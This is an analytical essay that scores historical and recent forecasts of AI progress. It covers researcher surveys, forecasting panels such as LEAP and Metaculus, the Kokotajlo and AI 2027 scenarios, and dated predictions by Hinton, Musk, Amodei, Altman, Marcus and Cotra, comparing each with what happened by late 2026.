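Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later examined whether older people predict shorter waits for AI, as the theory implies. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, practically zero.

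#### Corrections

The study's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by the forecaster's field.

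| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster is strongest among people trying to build general AI, who may know more about it or may have chosen the work because they were optimistic.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates and unsuitable entries and added some missing ones, bringing the total to 65 predictions. The median prediction was that AI would arrive in 30 years, and all six predictions made before 1980 expected it sooner. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. But the sample is far from random. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from three sources: the earliest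 AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists and one series of interviews. People who volunteer predictions also give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed resembled the whole set, and inferred that newer predictions probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions would have failed. Half of those six would be 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the rest, even if forecasters never change their habits.

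AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away, which suggests that forecasters were not learning much. This is not conclusive, because an honest forecaster's predicted date can also move a year later every year.

### What past failure implies now

The argument from past failure treats today's forecasts as the latest in a long series. If *n* earlier predictions of the same kind have all failed, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. For the 15 failures in the database, that is about 6%. The rule assumes that the failures are independent, but several came from the same few people and used similar reasoning. If they count as only three independent failures, the chance rises to 20%.

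Conversable Economist argues more modestly that experts excited by recent advances may tend to underestimate what remains to be done, though overoptimism in 1957 does not prove that later optimism is unfounded.

One reply is that every success comes after a series of failures, because predictions stop once the event has happened. Suppose that every year from 1967 to 1996, someone had wrongly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion that year. Laplace's rule would have given the same prediction for 1997 a 3% chance, the lowest yet, and Deep Blue won that year. People would see a string of failed predictions before AI arrives, whether it is one year away or a hundred.

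But the failures count against the reasoning behind them. For example, suppose one school of forecasters gives AI an 80% chance of arriving within 20 years, another gives it a 20% chance, and a reader trusts both equally. If 20 years pass without it, the reader should put only 20% of their trust in the optimistic school. Whether forecasters in 2026 should also lose trust depends on how similar their reasoning is to that of the earlier optimists.

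Forecasters now have much more evidence than Simon and Newell, who relied on a handful of programs, or Good, who relied on a guess about lizards. They have years of data on time horizons, pretraining loss and revenue, and their short-range predictions about these have mostly been too low. Armstrong and Sotala noted that experts judge best when they get quick feedback, which AI forecasters almost entirely lacked in 2012. Forecasters now get feedback every few months, though still not about the final milestones.

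The reasoning has hardly changed in another respect. Simon and Newell saw programs succeed at well-structured problems and concluded that ill-structured ones would soon follow. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for the similar assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical intelligent machine. Patel makes a comparable inference when he expects AI to go from proving theorems to automating research and then almost everything else, though he starts from far stronger evidence. The historical record is a good reason to doubt that inference, but it doesn't cast much doubt on whether AI will keep improving at tasks with checkable answers.

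The record doesn't favour any particular later date either. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should be much less certain, which makes surprisingly early dates more plausible as well as late ones. They argued that people can predict progress fairly well when it depends on steady work, but not when it needs a new insight, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would.

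## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

Most predictions from before 2012 that gave a date came from people who chose to make them. Surveys also reach people who would not have volunteered a date, and standing panels let researchers ask several groups the same question and compare their answers. The results of both still depend on who replies. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075. But 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that group was the most willing to reply, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI.

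### Who answers and how the question is put

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys. For the 2023 survey, its staff invited everyone they could contact who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15 per cent took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50.

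A low response rate distorts a survey's result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods answers that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median risk of human extinction (5%) as everyone else. This is convincing evidence about the risk estimates but little evidence about the dates, where the clearest bias AI Impacts measured was away from alarm. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years sooner than the rest, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

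The wording of the question strongly affects the forecasts. Respondents asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was by given years put it twice as far away as those asked in what year it would reach given probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two wordings equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate.

The method of combining answers also affects the forecast date. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the average is 35% but the median is 10%. A reanalysis on the AI Impacts site found that switching to medians would change the overall forecast a great deal, while using more flexible curves would hardly change it. Its author had very little confidence that medians were better.

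### The four AI Impacts surveys

The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2024 results came out in 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought".

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
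| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years over the next 14 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys in the table. The 2023 survey also drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found this had no notable effect on opinion.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11, and the average change was one year. If respondents had worked out the HLMI date from the steps leading to it, the HLMI and task forecasts should have moved together. The 13-year shift looks more like a change in respondents' general impression of AI, which makes it weak evidence about when HLMI will arrive.

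A separate survey in late 2019 suggests that forecasts had not been getting earlier in the years before it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the forecast date moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them for the change to be statistically significant.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. The table gives six of the most relevant. They told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, which, if anything, makes it easier for a task to count as feasible before its forecast date.

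| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a payment-processing site from scratch | By 2028 | Very probably done: agents had written a web browser and a C compiler by March 2026 |
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | By 2028 | Done: agents run their own training experiments |
| Replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2035 | Unclear: Claude Fable 5 could not match one paper's result even with its text |
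| Research and write such a paper | 2042 | Not reliably: expert reviewers rejected both papers in a 2026 test |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2045 | Done in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done in September 2026 |

The respondents' forecasts were off by only a year or two for routine software but by about 20 years for mathematics. They also wrongly expected AI to write good machine-learning papers before it proved important theorems, presumably because the theorems seem harder to people. The 2024 survey's forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem was about 2054, even later than the previous forecast. AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

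Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and many named work like their own. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Respondents may know best what makes their own work hard, and may also find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's job.

### The 2022 tournament

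AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, compared them with people who do. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in 2022. They forecast the risk of catastrophes from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with nearer-term events that would show who was more accurate. The superforecasters thought catastrophe much less likely than the experts did.

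One of the nearer-term questions was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this a low probability, but it was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. When AI won gold, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should have moved to about 79% in favour of the experts. The outcome justifies a smaller shift on any other subject. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, where the best guess is often that things will stay roughly as they are. Assuming this makes them less accurate when a technology is improving exponentially, but it may still work well for wars and pandemics.

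Forecasters were similarly cautious in a later pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in pace, matching in two years the progress made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but this does not settle the question because the estimate uses a later baseline and covers only one company.

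### The LEAP panel

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people roughly every month since summer 2025. It began with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Many of the public participants had taken part in earlier research and were more engaged than average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as a way to find out what these groups expect and why.

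#### A probability that was not one

LEAP's best-known early figure, 23%, is easy to misread. The institute asked experts what share of LEAP panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario of AI progress as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) misreported this as a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would resemble that scenario.

The share of panellists expected to describe progress as rapid can differ greatly from the probability that progress will be rapid. An expert might be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to describe it as rapid. Another might see a 50% chance of rapid progress but assume that most panellists will always choose the middle option. The blogger titotal and others pointed out the mistake of treating the two figures as the same, and according to a comment on the Forecasting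 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report. Asking about the panel's later verdict is still useful because it gives a vague question a definite answer.

#### Dates for AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

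Those dates assume that the panel agrees AGI has arrived before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them puts that at about 2057, roughly seven years later than the conditional date. This estimate treats the median answers as if they came from one person.

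The panel's date is more than 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's dates for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), even though TED-AI is a more demanding milestone. Part of the difference comes from requiring a commercial product and a majority of the panel, but most of it is probably real disagreement.

#### Questions with results

Several of the panel's short-range questions now have answers. The table compares what most forecasters expected with what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute and Todd.

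| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | About 3.1 hours by spring 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
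| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on output or employment by late 2026 | None | None |

The expert forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which noted that new models were already outpacing them. According to Todd's figure, AI passed the level forecast for 2030 five years early. The other forecasts were off by much less. AI companies reached the forecast revenue five months early, and the share of work tasks was 1.7 percentage points higher than forecast.

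When the survey opened on 20 April, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Todd dates the achievement to April. The model had nearly reached the experts' forecast for December, which implied growth only about as fast as the old trend of doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At the faster rates METR had already measured, it would have been well beyond that.

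The panel's next forecast also looks too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings (log₂(8 / 3.1)). AI would get there around October 2026 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and around February 2027 if it doubles every seven. Progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

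The superforecasters, who used to give the latest dates, now expect both AGI and the eight-hour horizon sooner than the experts do. They have also revised their views more. Panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people who had answered both times, so newcomers to the panel cannot explain the change.

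### The Metaculus community

Anyone can forecast on the website Metaculus, which combines the predictions and scores each person's record. Members can update their forecasts at any time, so they can react to news sooner than a yearly survey would show. The site has two main AGI questions, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and one, with stricter criteria, about the first general AI system.

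| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | 2060 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| Most of 2025 | – | 2032–2033 |
| February 2026 | About 2027 | 2031 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The 2023 date comes from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which put that date about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. The other dates up to February 2026 come from the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026), and the July figures come from Metaculus.

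Over six and a half years, the community moved its date for general AI almost 30 years earlier, so by its current estimate, its 2020 forecast was far too late. Its 2023 forecast of weakly general AI by January 2026 was too early. In July 2026, the community still expected to wait another 14 months. This is one of the few cases in which a large group of forecasters overestimated the speed of AI progress.

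The Metaculus date may depend more on how the question is defined than on progress in AI. The criteria for questions like these include a Turing test, a robotics task, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the programming test APPS, according to an analysis summarised on Longterm Wiki. A model can prove famous conjectures and still not qualify because it cannot control a robot, or because nobody has run the right kind of conversation test. The opposite problem, also raised in the analysis, is that a system could pass every test and still not work independently enough to replace a person. Both objections seem right, so the Metaculus date is a poor guide to when AI will do the work of a researcher.

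The Samotsvety forecasters faced the same problem when they chose what to forecast. A comment on their *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* favours a measure that nobody could dispute, the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. But it concedes that economic effects will probably lag behind what the most advanced systems can do, so a test that is easy to judge may come too late to be useful.

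### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and Todd thought only slightly. Todd judged that a reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

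With that correction, something forecast to take six months takes 18, three times as long. The delay is minor for a new coding tool, but if the same ratio held for a forecast of superhuman AI in three years, the wait could be nine years. Eighteen months of data cannot show whether errors in longer-range forecasts grow in proportion or stay at about a year.

The timing of the comparison also favours Todd's conclusion. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026. By October it was clear which of these AI had already beaten, but forecasts that were too high could still seem achievable. Scoring them early therefore tends to overstate the share that were too low. Todd says one of his own forecasts, a median of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too optimistic.

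How accurate forecasts turn out to be also depends on the questions asked. Panels often ask about test scores because anyone can check them, and AI companies work hard to raise those scores. One survey asked forecasters to predict revenue and public attitudes as well as test scores by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on the tests, too low on revenue and too high on how prominent an issue AI would become with the public. These respondents followed AI closely and had a median HLMI date of 2030. So "almost everyone" is too broad, at least for 2025, though Todd's comparison also covers much of 2026, when progress was faster.

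The same survey gives little evidence that accuracy on short-range forecasts shows who is right about superhuman AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the second group's small advantage was not statistically significant. Lifland and Erdil, for example, agreed about the next year's scores but disagreed by decades about what those scores would lead to.

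Most forecasters were right about the economy, including Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of it would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". They deserve less credit for this than for correctly forecasting a surprise, since almost any economist would have predicted little change over 18 months, whatever they thought of AI. But the absence of mass unemployment does count against people who expected it by now.

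The harder economic forecasts are still unresolved. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow 2% by 2030, as Wladawsky-Berger reports, while some industry leaders expected overall unemployment of at least 10–20%. Experts also expected 18% of American working hours to involve generative AI by then, while the public expected 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that even when the institute asked experts to assume rapid AI progress, the median expert gave only a 10% chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, a rate that doubles an economy in about seven years. If these experts are underestimating economic growth as badly as they underestimated progress on programming tests, that probability is much too low, but so far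 there is no sign of the same error in their economic forecasts.

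## Scenarios and leaders' predictions from 2016 to 2026, scored

Forecasting panels answer other people's questions, but people who publish their own predictions must also choose what to predict. Their records therefore show whether they foresaw the right developments as well as the right dates. Daniel Kokotajlo published two of the most detailed sets of predictions, in 2021 and 2025.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

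In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo wrote a story about AI called *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, then did the same for 2023 and each later year. He meant it as one possible future and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

Much of the story came true. In it, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and by 2023 the hype is "insane" and revenue is high enough to recoup the cost of training within about a year. By 2025 developers focus less on making models bigger than on letting them run longer before they answer. They also link models into "bureaucracies", in which one model's output feeds the next, much like today's agent scaffolding. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026, but world economic growth does not speed up.

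*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) splits the predictions for 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and grades each one. Its totals contain an addition error, so the last row below gives the sum of the three years instead.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on those of the year before. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition, so someone else could easily get different totals. For example, the evaluation lists as one of Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) counts the same claim as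 a miss because some companies did train bigger models.

The clearest misses concern propaganda and chip supply. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to become so powerful that by 2026 the internet would split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He told Collier that he was basically wrong about this, though he is unsure by how much, because people who run propaganda campaigns don't publish their results. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them were late and the shortage got worse.

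Some events came sooner than in the story. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than 2024, and that AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2022 rather than 2025. Kokotajlo was right about when agents would arrive, but he thought companies would create them by training language models on games like Diplomacy. Companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead.

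One accurate scenario could be luck, and people would probably have forgotten this one if it had been wrong. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone could tell whether it would come true.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It puts the overall pace of progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of what the scenario predicted, a figure that combines separate grades for 15 measurable predictions.

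| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out. The group predicted that it would rise 13 points, but it rose only 2.5. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the group's timeline model, but at only 66% of the pace in a graph that the group had published with an error.

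The overall figure depends on how the grades are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The group prefers the lower figure because it is less sure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there will be. That seems reasonable, but the choice of average makes about as much difference as the group's later revision did.

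The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, although some were easy. For example, its account of how companies train models was already true when the scenario appeared. FutureSearch, a company whose forecasters had worked with the group, says a story is hard to grade because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90% and used 75% in their own forecasts. They had also dropped some older predictions on which the scenario had done badly, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the increase does not mean that AI progress had sped up by ten percentage points.

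Revenue was well ahead of the scenario by then. The scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by September. Valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario by spring but have since fallen behind again. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

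The group's largest error was expecting many more people to name AI as an important issue. The survey it chose to measure this showed no increase, though Lifland and colleagues suspect that it was a poor measure. They also consider the scenario's mid-2026 chapter a miss, because China's government has apparently not merged the country's AI projects or given priority to acquiring chips. The chapter was more accurate about Chinese models, which it put about six months behind the best American ones, while the group estimated the real gap at about four months.

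Time horizons may also get a worse grade at the end of 2026 than they did in February. The timeline model's central path has AI reaching an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. The record was 3.1 hours in spring 2026, and doubling every 3.6 months from there would bring it to only about 14 hours by the end of December. Horizons kept pace with the model while its curve was fairly flat, but the curve then becomes much steeper.

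### The dispute over uplift

In February the group gave its lowest grade, 17%, to uplift in AI research. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic took this to mean that AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. Lifland replied that the figure compares rates of progress, not levels. The 80% that the critic quoted for revenue also compares rates, but it averages the figures for revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%.

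Kokotajlo argued that 17% was misleading even as a rate. When the group wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and the group overestimated how much AI was already helping. Suppose forecasters believe that AI speeds up research by 10% and predict that this will rise to 20% within a year. They later learn that the true figure was 5% and has since doubled to 10%. AI's contribution has doubled, as they predicted, but measured from their original 10% it hasn't grown, so their grade is zero. The AI Futures Project therefore called its own grade arguably too harsh.

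The low grade still reflects a real error. If AI's contribution doubles every five months but starts at half the assumed level, it will reach any later level five months late. Lifland accepts that this counts against the forecast. He also points out that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade compares one educated guess with another.

By November the estimate had gone from below the scenario's figure to above it. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from METR's report on Anthropic. That implies software progress about 2.5 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times in the scenario at the end of 2026. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly during the year or the February estimate was too low.

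### Company leaders and Hinton

Company leaders usually make predictions in interviews and essays, often without defining their terms. In this section, a prediction is right if the event happened, in the ordinary sense of the words, by the last date the person gave. The same rule applies to optimists and sceptics.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The advice was still wrong, because radiologists also consult with doctors and patients and would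 have been needed even with better image analysis.

In 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. Both deadlines have passed. AI now outperforms people in much of mathematics, but not in most other work. In January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest.

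Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In January 2026, four months after the six-month deadline, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* concluded that AI was not yet writing 90% of all software code.

Amodei's forecast came closer at his own company, Anthropic. In October 2025 he said that AI was writing 90% of the code there and at some of its customers. But in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that the share across the company was 70–90%, so it may not have reached 90% by then. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It is much harder to say when the worldwide share will pass 90%, because most companies don't publish a figure and they count in different ways. Some, for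 example, count a line as AI-written even if a person rewrote it.

In March 2025 Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, the forecast Redwood Research gave a 6% chance. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that such a system could prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels. AI has proved unsolved theorems, and it can write difficult software from scratch when the requirements are clear. But it shows little sign of writing extremely good novels, and agents still can't reliably carry out open-ended research. The deadline has not quite passed, but the prediction will probably prove too early.

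Sam Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says this prediction did not come true, but describes it as a prediction about fully autonomous AI, which is stronger than what Altman wrote. Altman was partly right about programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, although METR's trial that spring found that AI slowed experienced developers. In most other jobs, agents made little difference that year.

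Altman's best result so far came on a target he set in October 2025, for OpenAI to have an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it had succeeded, but the company had also defined "intern" and judged the result itself. In October its agents still failed at most tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That may be good enough for an intern, but an outside judge could reasonably have required more.

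### Gary Marcus

Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei had been too optimistic about AGI, but that far more people had made the opposite mistake of dismissing it as science fiction. Sceptics' mistakes are harder to find because sceptics give fewer dates, though Gary Marcus is an exception.

In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of these five tasks by 2029: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and translate published proofs into symbolic form. Musk did not accept. GPT-6 Astra has since translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which is at least as hard as the last task. Agents also write programs much longer than 10,000 lines, though perhaps not without bugs. Whether AI understands films and novels depends on how strict the judge is, so Marcus's prediction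 could fail well before 2029 even if no robot can cook.

Marcus has a second bet, which is harder for him to lose, with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the ten are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, so AI has to do at least one of these. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. These odds are fair if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning.

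For 2025, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive and that agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. Both were right, but they deserve limited credit because predicting no dramatic change within a year is usually safe. His worst miss was dismissing Eric Schmidt's forecast of a breakthrough in mathematics, which came true 14 months later.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
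| Hinton (2016): deep learning will do better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them by 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk (2020): AI vastly smarter than humans | 2025 | Not achieved | Wrong |
| Kokotajlo (2021): useful AI assistants, with no effect on economic growth | 2026 | Both happened | Right |
| Kokotajlo (2021): the internet splits into propaganda territories | 2026 | Did not happen | Wrong |
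| Marcus (2022): AI will do fewer than three of five tasks | 2029 | One done, another close | Open |
| Musk (2024): AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | True only in a few fields | Wrong |
| Marcus (2024): AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet judged | Open |
| Altman (2025): agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Mostly in programming | Partly right |
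| Marcus (2025): no AGI, and agents unreliable | End of 2025 | Both true | Right |
| Amodei (2025): AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Not reached across the software industry | Wrong |
| Marcus (2025): a mathematical breakthrough is "pure fantasy" | No date | Breakthrough in September 2026 | Wrong |
| Altman (2025): automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced one | Right by OpenAI's own standard |
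| Anthropic (2025): "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Not yet achieved | Open, probably too early |

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Unlike most of the people in that table, Ajeya Cotra gives medians, ranges and probabilities, and publishes the results, good or bad.

In December 2024, Cotra forecast AI progress for 2025 and was too optimistic about nearly every test score. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 2% to 24% a week after the forecast. Cotra underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue, forecasting $17 billion when it reached $30.5 billion. Cotra noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that forecasters are usually assumed to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical value.

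Several of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were too low. Cotra forecast a best time horizon of 24 hours, but it reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra guessed that it would end the year above 100 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours would bring it to about 96 hours by then. Cotra also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $110 billion of combined annualised revenue by December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

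Progress on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was closer to the forecast. Cotra expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Lifland and colleagues put it at 161 in August and rising by 15 points a year, a rate that would bring it to about 167 by the end of the year.

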